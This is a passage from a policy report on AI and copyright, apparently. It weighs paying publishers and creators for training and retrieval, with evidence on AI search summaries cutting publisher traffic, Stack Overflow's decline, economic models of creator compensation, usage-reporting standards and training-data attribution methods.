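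Developers could also move their work abroad. In a panel discussion published in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026), Samuelson noted that Japan, Singapore and Israel have broad exemptions for AI training, and warned that American development might move there if courts rejected fair use. That risk is real for a rule about copying, because such a rule applies where the copying happens, but it is much smaller for a charge on output such as Senftleben's.

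### Why many opponents make an exception for retrieval

Sag objects to requiring payment for training, but he accepts that there is a case for licensing retrieval when the answer quotes or closely paraphrases what the system fetched. The Wikimedia Foundation makes a similar distinction in its brief to Judge Stein.

The scale argument doesn't apply when a system retrieves sources to answer a question. In Sag's example, a user asks Claude why a court let Google keep its Chrome browser. Claude fetches about a dozen news articles and combines them, so each article supplies a visible part of the answer, and leaving one out might change it. The company also can't rely on an old copy, because the ruling was recent.

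According to Samuelson, courts let Google scan millions of books because people used the result to find information about books, but refused to let the Internet Archive lend digital copies that people would read. Training is closer to Google's use of books, while a chatbot that gives the substance of this morning's lead story in much of the newspaper's own wording is closer to the Internet Archive's lending.

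Even with this exception, a service could report the bare facts from a newspaper's articles for free, and a blogger whose page a chatbot quotes twice a year would be owed too little to make the payment worthwhile.

### Information that doesn't depend on charging copiers

If developers owe nothing for training, the material they train on has to be funded some other way. Much of it never depended on copying fees.

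Newspapers have shared costs since 1846, when several New York papers formed what became the Associated Press (AP). Members paid for correspondents that none could afford alone. The arrangement has worked for wars, elections and sports results, which every paper needs and is willing to share. It has worked less well for investigations, because a paper that has found lead in the water doesn't want its competitors to publish the story the same morning. It stops members from free-riding on each other, but AP still had to go to court in 1918 to stop an outsider from copying its news. American newspapers now provide only about a tenth of AP's income, and two large chains, Gannett and McClatchy, stopped using most of its journalism in 2024.

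Subscriptions sell access to a whole publication. They pay for national newspapers such as The New York Times, which has more than 12 million subscribers, and for financial and trade news, whose readers make money from knowing things early. They work badly for a single investigation in a medium-sized city. At $100 a year, the newspaper would need 800 extra subscribers to cover the $80,000 it spent on the lead story, and residents can learn the result from a neighbour. Copying also weakens subscriptions, because a reader who can get the same articles from a chatbot has less reason to subscribe.

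Governments have paid for information in several ways. In 1792 Congress gave American newspapers cheap postage and let editors mail copies to one another for free so they could reprint each other's stories. This spread political news across a large country, but most of the papers employed few reporters. British households pay a television licence fee, which brings the BBC about £3.8 billion a year and supports news, drama and children's programmes. Grants and university salaries support most basic science. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* notes that academic researchers seldom earn money directly from their papers, so a fee for training on journals would go more to publishers than to scientists.

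Few governments pay novelists enough to live on, and public money is least dependable for journalism about the people who control it. In 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had approved for American public broadcasting, after President Trump accused the broadcasters of bias.

Volunteers have written the largest encyclopedia in history, free software, and millions of answers to technical questions. They are good at summarizing and correcting what is already known. Wikipedia's rules forbid original research, so it could report the lead in the city's water only after the newspaper or someone else had published it. Volunteer work therefore replaces some paid writing but depends on other paid writing for new information.

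### Paying for a reliable supply

Developers sometimes pay for material they could legally use without paying. Anyone may download Wikipedia for free, but in 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation began selling Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that gives large companies a continuous feed of changes in a consistent format, with guaranteed reliability. Google became the first paying customer in 2022, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have since signed up. In the year to June 2024, the service earned about $3.4 million, less than 2 percent of the foundation's income.

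Sag thinks many of the deals publishers cite as proof of a licensing market are closer to payments for access than to copyright licences. Reddit, for example, couldn't sue an AI company for copying its users' posts, yet Google and OpenAI both pay it. Programs that scrape a website break when its design changes, and scraping may breach the site's terms of use. A paid connection avoids both problems. OpenAI's agreements with Axel Springer and News Corp, as Sag reads them, buy access to paywalled articles and the right to summarize them in answers.

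Publishers' lawyers distrust the "access" label. Smith thinks some developers license only "access" to hedge their legal position, and Stratton says this may help them deny that a training market exists. Both explanations can be true of the same contract. If Sag is right about most of the deals, they are weak evidence of a market for training rights, and the precedent that Lemley and Noti-Victor fear is less likely.

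A great advantage of charging for access is that a publisher can do it without winning a fair use case. It suits sources that change constantly, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and a newswire, because developers have to keep coming back for current copies. It works very badly for novelists because a finished novel doesn't change. A developer needs to obtain it only once and, if training is fair use, may be able to do so for the price of a second-hand paperback.

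## Does unpaid use shrink the supply of information, and would payment restore it?

The case for paying authors and publishers rests on a prediction that they will produce less if AI companies use their work without paying. For that to happen, the copying has to take readers or buyers from the source, the loss has to reduce the source's income, and the lower income has to make it produce less. A newspaper might lose only readers who brought in little money, replace lost advertising with subscriptions, or have an owner who covers its losses. Most of the research concerns visits, which are easier to count than newsroom output.

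### How much the original outlet kept

Newsrooms were copying each other quickly long before chatbots. For *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything the main French news media put online in 2013, a total of 2.5 million documents. Their software grouped the documents into about 25,000 stories, identified which outlet broke each one, and searched every later article for passages identical to earlier ones.

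A quarter of the stories reached a competitor's site in under four minutes, although the average delay was nearly three hours. Only 32.6 percent of the text was original, so each original passage appeared about three times. Much of the copied text came from news agencies, whose customers pay to reuse it. Even excluding agency text, the average article took 16 percent of its text from other outlets, counting only exact copying and not rewording. Only 3.4 percent of documents named the competitor they had copied.

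Cagé and colleagues estimate that original reporting attracted between 45 and 61 percent of the audience, compared with about a third if readers had picked among the copies at random. An article whose share of original text was 50 percentage points higher drew about 45 percent more readers. The researchers think many readers look at several sites and prefer the fullest account, since a typical copy contained only about a tenth of the original article. Outlets that break stories may also gain a reputation that brings readers back.

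These figures are for audience, which the researchers had to estimate from each article's shares on social media. They did not measure income or how much reporting newsrooms did. As a rough illustration, suppose the newspaper's story about lead in the water could earn $100,000 across every site that carried it. At 45 to 61 percent, the newspaper would keep $45,000 to $61,000, which is more than a third but less than the $80,000 the investigation cost. In the version published in 2019, Cagé and colleagues say that copying may severely threaten the commercial survival of news media, but that readers' preference for originals reduces the danger.

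A chatbot weakens the protection they found. It can combine the substance of several articles into an answer that may be fuller than any one of them, and the reader doesn't see the competing versions side by side.

### Clicks lost to AI summaries

When Google News closed in Spain, publishers lost visits, so its headlines had been sending them readers. Google's AI Overviews instead reduce visits to publishers' sites. The best evidence is a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

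On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, 38 percent less than the 0.61 average for people whose summary the extension had hidden. The share of searches that ended without any such click rose from 54 to 72 percent. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. People who saw summaries didn't search more often, which could have offset the lost clicks, and they were no more satisfied with their searches.

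The whole loss came from searches where the summary sat at the top of the page rather than lower down. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8 percent and wrote that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of clicks. Google has said that the visits it still sends are higher quality, but the researchers found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached.

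*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found a similar gap. Users clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI Overview. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1 percent. The difference may exist because Google writes summaries for questions that need no further reading, and the researchers make no causal claim. However, the experiment suggests that the type of question explains little of the difference. With the summaries hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times on questions that would have triggered one and 0.66 times on the rest.

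Summaries appeared on about 42 percent of searches in the experiment, which implies that Google sent other sites roughly 16 percent fewer clicks overall. If half the readers of the lead story come through Google, a 16 percent drop in those clicks shrinks the newspaper's audience by 8 percent. Its income falls from $100,000 to $92,000, which still covers the investigation. If all its readers came through Google and every search for the story produced a summary, its income would fall to $62,000 and it would lose $18,000 on the investigation. We therefore can't infer much about any one publisher from the experiment's average until we know how that publisher gets its readers.

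Wikipedia lost a smaller share of its traffic. Google made AI Overviews available to all American users in May 2024 but did not do so in Germany or France until later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare monthly visits from search engines before and after the American launch, for about half a million articles that exist in both English and German and a similar number in English and French. Visits to the English articles fell 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French. The paper estimates the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

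Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole decline was among American readers, search engines sent Wikipedia 12 to 14 percent fewer of them, not far from the 16 percent implied by the experiment. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected readers of English Wikipedia differently from May 2024 onward, a weakness that Agarwal and Sen point out.

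Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured visits but not edits. They cite a study of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia that found clearer evidence of a decline in readers than in edits. They also cite research that found people posted more comments on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries often cite Reddit. AI summaries can therefore bring contributors to a discussion site while taking readers from a reference site.

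### Questions that programmers no longer post

Output has plainly collapsed on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
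| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow fell 39 percent in the six years to 2022, and many programmers complained of unfriendly moderators. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and the number of questions fell 92 percent over the next three years. These counts leave out deleted questions and don't cover answers, but the later decline is too steep for the old complaints alone to explain.

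In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python. The questions dated from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from a third of the total to about 7 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic questions declined mainly in popular subjects, on which the models had seen plenty of examples. Other programming languages showed the same pattern, most strongly the widely used ones.

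Programmers post far fewer hard questions than they did in 2022, though easy questions have fallen by a larger proportion. Han and colleagues conclude that harder and less common knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the same shares held across the whole site, programmers posted about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and at most 59,000 in 2025.

An earlier study had more hopeful results. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*, Neha Sharma and a co-author examined 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions posted from 2018 to 2023. Questions that combined subjects in a new way rose 3.9 percent after ChatGPT appeared, or about 1,672 more a month. In July 2026, the entire site received fewer questions than that monthly increase.

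Some of this decline doesn't harm the public. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot is better off, and another version of a basic question would have added little to the archive. The public loses out when the question is new, because the answer stays in a private conversation where other people can't find it. Payment probably wouldn't bring those questions back. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, and the number of questions fell by nearly three-quarters the next year. People posted because they needed help, and paying the site's owner doesn't give them a reason to post again.

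### Photographers who withdrew

Christian Peukert has also studied a case that directly involves AI training. In August 2020 Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, released a dataset describing 25,000 nature photographs, which companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not.

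Photographers with pictures in the set left Unsplash at a higher rate, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40 percent. Professionals and popular photographers reacted most strongly. People with several pictures in the set cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The researchers estimate that releasing the whole collection for commercial AI would have halved the rate of new uploads to the site.

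This measures supply to only one website. The same photographers didn't post less on Instagram, so they seem to have kept taking pictures but stopped giving them to Unsplash. Lost income isn't the obvious cause, since they had been giving the pictures away. The reaction grew as image generators became better known, so some may have feared competition from AI. Others may simply have objected to the use of their pictures. For people like these, a right to refuse might do more to restore supply than a small payment.

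### Have newsrooms cut back?

Evidence on publishers' income comes mostly from the advertising trade. PPC Land reports that Index Exchange, which auctions advertising space, saw fewer opportunities to show ads at 69 percent of its publishers during 2025, with an average decline of 14 percent. The advertising company Teads told investors that page views across its publishers fell 10 to 15 percent in one quarter, and that higher prices per ad didn't cover the loss. The German publisher Bauer said in April 2026 that it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, citing clicks lost to AI Overviews as one reason. These reports suggest that publishers' income is falling, but none of them separates the effect of AI from that of a weak advertising market or a publisher's other troubles.

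The most careful study of newsrooms, Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), found no sign that newsrooms cut back between ChatGPT's launch and May 2024. It used job advertisements, archived web pages and three sources of traffic data. The share of job postings that were for editorial and content roles rose. Publishers didn't publish more text, as they might have if they were filling their sites with machine-written articles, but they added many more interactive features and advertising tools to their pages.

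That is some evidence against an early collapse in reporting, but it is weaker than it seems. The editorial share can rise if a publisher cuts other jobs faster, and an advertised job may never lead to a reporter being hired. Page counts don't distinguish a four-month investigation from a rewritten press release. The period also ends just as Google launched AI Overviews to the American public, and Zhao and Berman's data show traffic falling further after that.

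They also tested the effect of using robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay out, as about three-quarters of large publishers had done. Visits fell about 7 percent in the six weeks after a publisher did this, compared with publishers that hadn't yet blocked crawlers or never did. A panel of households showed a similar decline, but it included too few people to be sure. Zhao and Berman suspect that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers that blocked them, so fewer people thought to visit their sites. Publishers can therefore also lose readers by refusing unpaid use, at least while their competitors keep supplying the chatbots.

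### When payment ends a creator's own sales

None of these studies observed what happens when AI companies pay, so the case that payment would restore lost output depends on economic models. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest, complicates that case. It models a website, like the picture agency Shutterstock, that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI system trained on it. The paper compares training on the work without extra payment to sharing the AI income and letting creators opt out.

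In an example with numbers that fit their equations, a website sells the work of two photographers to 1,000 customers, who want one picture each. A picture that exactly matches a customer's taste is worth $8 if it comes from the stronger photographer and $6 if it comes from the weaker one. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line between the two styles, and a photographer's picture loses up to $10 in value as the customer's taste gets further from her style. The AI system has learned from both photographers and can match any taste exactly, so its pictures are worth $7 to everyone. The website sets all the prices and gives each photographer half the income from her own sales. The weaker photographer will stay only if she earns at least $400.

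Without payment for training, the website charges $7 for an AI picture and keeps all of it, but it keeps only half the price of a photograph. It would like to sell AI pictures to everybody, but the weaker photographer would then earn nothing, leave, and take her pictures out of the training data, which would make the AI pictures worse. So the website prices photographs at $4, and she sells 200 and receives exactly the $400 she needs.

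If the website must share half its AI income equally between the photographers, the weaker photographer's share covers her costs even if she sells nothing. The website no longer needs to protect her sales, and each $4 photograph it sells displaces a $7 AI picture, so it raises the price of photographs to $7.50. That is more than anyone will pay for hers, and only the 50 customers closest to the stronger photographer's style still buy a photograph.

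| | No payment for training | Half of AI income shared |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 200 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 400 | 50 |
| AI pictures sold | 400 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $400 | $1,663 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $800 | $1,850 |
| Website's income | $4,000 | $3,513 |
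| Customers' gain above the price paid | $1,000 | $13 |

Both photographers earn more. The total of the last four rows rises from $6,200 to about $7,040 because more customers receive a picture that suits them exactly. But customers lose almost all their gain, since the website charges the full value of an AI picture and has raised the price of photographs. In this example the website also loses money, and would share its income only if the law required it. With other numbers, sharing can cost the website less than keeping photographs affordable.

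The difference grows as AI improves. Without payment, the website raises the price of AI pictures as they get better but doesn't change the photographers' prices or sales, because it still needs the photographers. With payment, it keeps raising the price of photographs. Once AI pictures are worth $8 in the example, the stronger photographer sells nothing either, and both earn money only from payments for training.

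This result depends on several assumptions. One is that the website sets the price of photographs; a photographer who could set her own might undercut the AI pictures. Another is that customers can get exactly what they want from the AI system without effort. Luo and colleagues find that photographers regain sales if it takes enough work. The result also assumes equal sharing. If the website instead paid according to how much each photographer's work improved the AI, someone whose pictures added little might earn too little to stay.

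The most important assumption is that a creator who leaves takes her training data with her, and that the website's AI can't earn anything without such data. This gives even an unpaid photographer some power over the website. A newspaper has hardly any such power over OpenAI, which has already trained on its archive and can find its next story rewritten elsewhere. Free use therefore doesn't protect the newspaper's sales, so the finding that payment causes the loss of sales doesn't apply. The warning about what payment replaces does still apply. A local paper that depended on payments from an AI company would have an income but fewer readers of its own to turn into subscribers. Agarwal and Sen raise the same worry about licences from Google.

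Luo and colleagues also hold the quality of each photographer's work fixed. In their model, photographers decide whether to stay, but not how many pictures to take. The model therefore shows who earns what, but it can't show whether payment would lead to better work.

### Why strong rights may not be enough

*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models creators who choose the quality of their work. Many creators each try to give the best answer to a question, and a better answer takes more effort. One AI company buys their work and combines it. If the company may take everything for free, creators earn nothing and produce nothing. With strong property rights and no cost of making deals, they produce, but the combined answer reaches only half the quality that would be best for society.

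A simplified example shows how a single buyer can cause this. Suppose each unit of quality is worth $100 to the public, and the first unit costs a creator $10 to produce, the second $20, and so on. Society gains from every unit up to the tenth. But the buyer pays the same price for every unit, so to get more units it has to raise the price on all of them. Ten units would cost it $100 each and leave no profit. It makes the most profit, $250, by buying only five units at $50 each.

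The price falls further when creators' work is similar. If ten newspapers cover the same council meeting, an AI company that buys one report already has most of what is in the other nine. Each newspaper that sells reduces what the others can charge, without taking that harm into account. This also explains the study's "originality penalty". The company pays original creators no less per unit of quality, but society would want far more effort from them than from people who repeat the common view. A price that is too low for everyone therefore discourages original creators most.

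The proposed remedy is a collective like ASCAP that bargains for everyone and sets a minimum price. AI companies would pay a large fixed fee and a small charge based on volume. The collective would deduct a small percentage of each work's earnings to fund bonuses based on originality and cost. Suppose it deducts 10 percent, and the newspaper's water investigation and a rival's rewrite each earn $5,000 from AI use. Each receives $4,500. If the bonus covers 30 percent of the cost of fully original work, the newspaper gets another $24,000 and the rewrite gets no bonus.

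The collective would have to judge originality and check costs, but the model assumes the collective already knows both. Software like Cagé and colleagues' could detect copied text but would miss a careful rewrite. The researchers recognize that members who mostly write routine articles might also vote to abolish the bonus. They describe parts of the work as preliminary, including their proposed collective and their expectation that AI systems will decline as original creators leave.

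Their finding that free use ends all creation also depends on an assumption in the current version that creators can sell only to the AI company, not to readers. Most publishers have other customers, which is why unpaid training hasn't stopped newspapers and novelists from creating new work so far. A model that could answer the question would combine direct sales, which Luo and colleagues include, with a choice of how much to invest in new work.

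Another kind of payment doesn't involve training data. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a website where people either make things themselves at a cost or generate them with AI for free. Without intervention, the AI users produce too much on some subjects and too little on others. If the website returns part of its income to certain creators under a fixed rule, it can draw more people back to making valuable work themselves, and earn more, without detecting who used AI. That result depends on one website profiting from a better mix of material, whereas no single company bears the loss when a city loses its only investigative reporter.

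In these models, payment restores the supply of new work only when the amount paid increases with the quantity or quality of work someone produces. Peukert's licence meets this condition by assumption, since creators respond to the rate. A fixed yearly sum for an archive doesn't, even if it keeps the publisher in business.

### The sources most at risk

Sites that depend on advertising and give short, complete answers, such as how-to guides, definitions, and basic medical or school information, seem most at risk. PPC Land reports that health and education sites showed the sharpest declines in the advertising data. Many other pages could supply the same answer, so an AI service can lose one without its users noticing, and few readers know such a site well enough to visit it directly.

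Sites run by volunteers can also lose contributors when they lose visits. At Wikipedia, this damage would appear slowly, as older editors leave and no new readers take their place. Question-and-answer sites depend even more on visits, because each question is both a visit and a contribution. Their hardest problem is new technology. A chatbot can answer a basic Python question from 15 years of posts, but no such archive will exist for a programming tool released next year unless its makers write one or users discuss it in public.

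The local newspaper falls somewhere between these and the safest sources. Its weather forecasts and council meeting reports are much easier to replace than its water investigation, but they may bring in the readers and advertising that pay for it. An AI service that replaces them could therefore weaken investigative reporting even if it never summarizes an investigation.

Financial news services and national papers with millions of subscribers are safer, as long as their articles stay behind a paywall. Sites that people visit to interact with each other are also safer, if the research on Reddit is right.

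### What would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the number of original news stories published each year. Researchers could repeat the French study for each year from 2021 to 2026, using software that also recognizes rewording, and add each outlet's income and number of reporters. If AI search is reducing reporting, the number of original stories should have fallen most at outlets that relied heavily on Google for readers, and after their visits and income fell. If outlets with loyal direct readers cut back just as much, something else is probably responsible.

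A longer experiment would be better still. Google could switch off AI Overviews for searches in randomly chosen cities for a year or two, and researchers could compare what local newsrooms there and in other cities earned, whom they hired and what they published. Two weeks of browsing can't show these effects. Britain's rule letting publishers withdraw their pages from AI features will also produce useful data, but the publishers that choose to withdraw will differ from those that don't.

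To test whether payment increases the supply of information, researchers would need to track what publishers do with the money. Australia's new fund pays outlets largely according to how many editorial workers they employ. If it works, those outlets should hire more reporters and publish more original stories than similar outlets that receive little or nothing. Counting editorial jobs won't be enough, because outlets might instead give existing staff new job titles. To test payment for AI training, a developer could buy licences from a randomly chosen half of a large group of similar writers or photographers, then compare how much new work the two halves produced over the following years. In 2020 Unsplash accidentally ran something close to the unpaid version of this experiment, but nobody has yet run the paid version.

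## Can a system tell whose work it used, and does credit help the source?

Payments can encourage new work only if they reach the people who do it, so someone has to establish whose work an AI system used. Music collectives have struggled for a century to establish whose songs were played. A collective that monitors one broadcast hour in ten will probably miss a song that stations play five times a year, and the songwriter then gets nothing. Streaming seemed likely to solve this problem because services such as Spotify and Apple Music record every play.

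In 2021, 20 streaming services handed over $424 million in unmatched royalties, according to The MLC's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective Receives $424 Million in Historical Unmatched Royalties*. Billboard reported that Apple Music supplied over $163 million of this and Spotify over $152 million. The services also sent nine billion lines of data. They knew how often people had played each recording but not whom to pay for the song. A record company names the performer when it delivers a recording, but the writers may be four other people with four publishers, one of whom never registered a share.

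Articles are easier to identify than songs, because a web address usually shows who published the page. But the publisher may have bought the text from a news agency or copied it from a rival, and a forum's address doesn't identify who wrote a post. How well anyone can count the uses of a work depends on whether the system retrieved it or trained on it.

### What a retrieval log can show

When a resident asks whether the water is safe, an AI system might fetch twenty pages, pass six to the model, write an answer that depends mainly on two, link to three and quote one. The resident may click none of the links. Any of these counts could reasonably define "use", and each would divide a royalty fund differently.

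The newspaper's server log shows only that an AI company fetched an article, and the newspaper may miss even that. Langer, a journalist who covers AI in the media, points out that the company can fetch an article once, keep a copy and use it in a thousand answers. The log would show a single visit from months ago.

A coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) wants AI companies to report the rest. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News founded it in February 2026. More than 40 further members, including The New York Times, had joined by mid-October, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. On October 2 it released version 1.0 of a standard format for usage reports. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, lists its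 five events:

- Retrieved: the system obtains the article, whether from the publisher's site or from a stored copy.
- Grounded: the article enters the text that the model reads before it answers.
- Cited: the answer refers to the article.
- Presented: the reader sees some of the article's content.
- Engaged: the reader does something with it, such as clicking the link.

None of these events shows that an answer relied on an article. An article counts as grounded once the model is given it to read, even if the answer uses nothing from it. In the draft that Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* explains, "engaged" covered more than visits. It included expanding an answer or spending time reading it, neither of which brings the newspaper a reader.

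Scholarly publishing has a narrower rule for what counts as use. Silverchair's *Working Without a Rubric* describes guidance under which an article that an AI tool evaluates and then discards doesn't count. Repeat views of a summary the tool wrote in advance don't count either. A news publisher would lose heavily under that second exclusion, because a popular story might have one stored summary and 10,000 readers.

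The bigger weakness is that a publisher can verify only one of the five events, retrieval. The company that would owe the money reports the other four. Suppose a licence pays a cent each time a service grounds an answer in an article. If the service uses a newspaper's lead story in 50,000 answers and reports 30,000, the newspaper loses $200 and has no record that contradicts the report. Langer notes that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not that it was true or complete.

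David Buttle, one of the standard's main designers, told Langer that publishers should write audit rights into their licences and let intermediaries check the data. He compares this to online advertising, where fraud was rampant until independent verification became routine. The comparison is reasonable, but advertisers could refuse to pay until someone checked the numbers, and publishers have less power over a company that already has their articles.

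SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* shows how a licence could supply some of that power. A publisher that states its terms in RSL, the machine-readable licensing format, can make reporting a condition of the licence and set the minimum detail required. This works only on companies that want a licence. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed by early October. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have, however, begun reporting some usage in their own formats. Britain's competition regulator has gone further than SPUR can by ordering Google to give publishers figures on its AI features.

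Some publishers doubt that they need usage data. Le Monde has guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has asked why it should pay fees to sit in SPUR's "passenger seat". A lump sum spares a publisher from counting uses, but when the contract comes up for renewal, only the AI company will know how often it used Le Monde's articles.

### What one source added to a model

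Training leaves no such log, because every answer draws on the same weights and none of those weights is labelled with the newspaper's name.

The most direct test, called leave-one-out comparison, is to retrain the model without the story and see what changes. If v is the value of a model's output, the story's contribution is v(all sources) − v(all sources except the story). The test needs a new training run for every source, and because two runs on identical data differ by chance, detecting a small effect takes many repetitions. To check 50 passages out of a tiny collection of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs.

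Leave-one-out also gives strange results when sources overlap. Suppose a chatbot earns $120 from answers about the city's water, and its model learned from the newspaper's investigation, a rival's complete rewrite of it, and a health site's guide to lead in drinking water. With only one of the news articles, the chatbot could report the contamination and earn $60. With only the guide, it could give general advice and earn $30. With the guide and either news article, it would earn the full $120, and adding the other article would earn nothing more.

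The chatbot loses nothing if either the newspaper's investigation or the rewrite is removed, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore credits the health site with $60 and both news articles with zero, and leaves the other $60 unassigned.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, accounts for overlap between sources. It measures how much each source adds when the sources are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

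| Order of arrival | Investigation | Rewrite | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, rewrite, guide | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Investigation, guide, rewrite | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Rewrite, investigation, guide | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Rewrite, guide, investigation | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Guide, investigation, rewrite | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Guide, rewrite, investigation | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| Average | $35 | $35 | $50 |

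The shares add up to exactly $120, which makes the method attractive for dividing royalties. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying copyright owners in proportion to their shares. It scores a combination of sources by how likely a model trained on them would be to produce the output in question.

Each combination of sources needs its own model, so three sources require seven models and twenty require more than a million. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls this repeated training infeasible even for models of moderate size. According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), a newer technique called In-Run Data Shapley approximates the shares during a single training run.

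### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the leave-one-out result from a model that already exists. For an article z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence = g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is the article's gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on the article. The gradient g(q) is the same list for the answer. If the two gradients are similar, training on the article probably made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the model's total error rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse discounts adjustments that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the training data.

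A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training stopped where the error was lowest, which rarely happens in large models.

Until recently, researchers seldom checked the results of influence methods against retrained models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did so in *Under the Influence*, using facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact. For the facts that only the full model had learned, they used three influence methods to look for the removed sentences. At best, 26 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. On a second collection of text, the figure was 35 percent. The methods did better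 on some points of grammar, reaching 86 percent on one.

The retraining also suggests that some knowledge has no particular source. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and removing the supporting sentences erased only 261 of them. A model can sometimes guess a person's birthplace from other facts it has learned, and then no one could fairly name a sentence that deserves payment for the answer.

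News is also difficult to attribute because many articles report the same facts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. With one document per fact, TRAK, a leading attribution method, recovered about 90 percent of the right documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10 percent. Its recovery rate fell close to zero when there were irrelevant documents that resembled the question. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, though the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

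Part of the cause is the usual error measure, which multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Once the model predicts a fact's key word with 99 percent confidence, that word keeps only a hundredth of its weight in the calculation, so the better the model learned from a source, the less credit the source gets. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored only the most relevant words in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Such a large gain from a simple change suggests the methods may improve quickly, though the test was easy, with a few thousand documents and one-word answers.

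The choice of attribution method also changes who gets paid. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, ran 12 methods on seven models. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately, but methods based on gradients, the model's internal states and shared wording ranked the training documents quite differently from one another. A publisher and a developer in a royalty dispute could therefore each pick the method that favours its own claim.

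Nobody can look up the right answer in a dispute over whose work a system used. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that open-ended text may mix facts, style and structure that correspond to no single training example, so researchers test their methods on proxies.

A royalty system can tolerate large errors if they cancel out. ASCAP's samples are inaccurate for individual plays but roughly accurate for hits. Influence scores, however, err in particular directions. In the Wikipedia test, 22 percent of the top-ranked items were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because the scoring formula inflates very short texts. Adding up a million answers would increase the money misallocated by this bias. Sindlinger and colleagues list unfair compensation among the risks of using these scores. Their largest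 model was trained on less than a two-thousandth as much text as Llama 3.

### The Swedish music licence

STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 music creators in Sweden, has built a licence based on estimates of how much musical works influence an AI system's output. According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, members opt in and register their works with a startup called Sureel. An AI developer may then train one version of a music generator on those works, and needs a new licence for the next version. The licence's first customer was Songfox, a small company that generates songs.

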